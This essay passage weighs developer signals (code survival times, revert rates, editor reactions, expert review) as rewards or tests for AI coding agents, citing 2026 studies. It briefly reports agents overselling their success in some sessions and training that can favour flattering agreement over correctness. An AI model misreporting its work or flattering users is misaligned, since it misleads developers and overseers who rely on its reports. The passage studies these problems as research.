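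*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) gives an idea of how long developers take to change code. It followed 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025. With each pull request weighted equally, developers had changed or deleted 34.5% of human-written lines, 24.1% of lines from agents that work under a developer's supervision, such as GitHub Copilot, and 38.0% of lines from the more autonomous agent Devin. For the lines that changed, the median time before the change was 40 days, long enough for Cursor to release about 190 new versions of Composer.

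Developers may change a line of code even when it is correct. Only about 36% of the commits that modified agents' code were bug fixes, and slightly more were improvements or new features. Whether agents' code appears to change sooner than human code can also depend on how researchers count. In their follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab ran 22 analyses comparing Devin's code with human code across projects. Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of them when the researchers treated every line as independent, but in only 3 when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Anyone who uses long-term survival as a reward has to make similar choices about what counts as a change.

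Reverting a commit is a clearer sign of regret, but it is rare. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of the human commits in the same comparison, and 0.17% of commits by another agent, Aider. A reward based on reverts would therefore count about 99 of every 100 Claude Code commits as good. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of reverts didn't rise as AI use grew. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reverts miss many defects. A developer who finds the rounding bug would probably correct one line rather than revert the whole commit.

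Late discoveries are also hard to use as rewards, because the model version that made the mistake is long out of date, but they work better as tests. Once the accountant has confirmed that two items at 19.99 with 15% off should carry 6.80 in tax, that figure can serve as a test of any later agent's checkout code.

### Haste, taste and flattery

Users may keep code because they think it is correct, or because they just want to finish. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, pull requests written with AI by people who don't own the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members. Users may also change correct code to suit their taste. If a developer renames every variable in a correct refund function, less of the original code survives. METR's maintainers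 similarly refused some working changes because of their style.

An agent can also reduce complaints by sounding successful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that if the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer agreement, the learned reward can favour agreeing with the user over being correct. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign of what training for short-term approval can do. But the cause is disputed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced flattery through every stage of training in fully open models and found that most of it appeared before training on people's preferences began.

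Both studies concern flattery in language models generally, and there is little evidence about coding agents. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions, but the analysis doesn't establish that training on users' reactions caused this.

### Comparison with expert review

| Signal | Delay | Cost | Coverage |
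|---|---|---|---|
| User's reaction in the editor | Within an hour at Cursor | Very low per session | Most sessions, but only faults the user notices |
| Merging, or survival until the merge | Until the merge | Low | 6% and 4% of OpenHands segments |
| Later changes and reverts | Median of 40 days for lines that change | Low, but someone must trace each fix to the agent's work | About a quarter to two-fifths of agents' lines; 1.1% of Claude Code's commits |
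| Expert review | Until an expert is free | High: an expert's time per change, or over 40 hours per FrontierCode task | Few changes, but including rules only the expert knows |

Experts are too expensive to judge every session, and METR found that they judge individual changes inconsistently. But they could still review a sample to measure how reliable the cheaper signals are. If people who know a company's rules reviewed 200 randomly chosen changes that users had accepted and found 20% of them wrong, the true error rate among accepted changes would probably be between about 15% and 26%.
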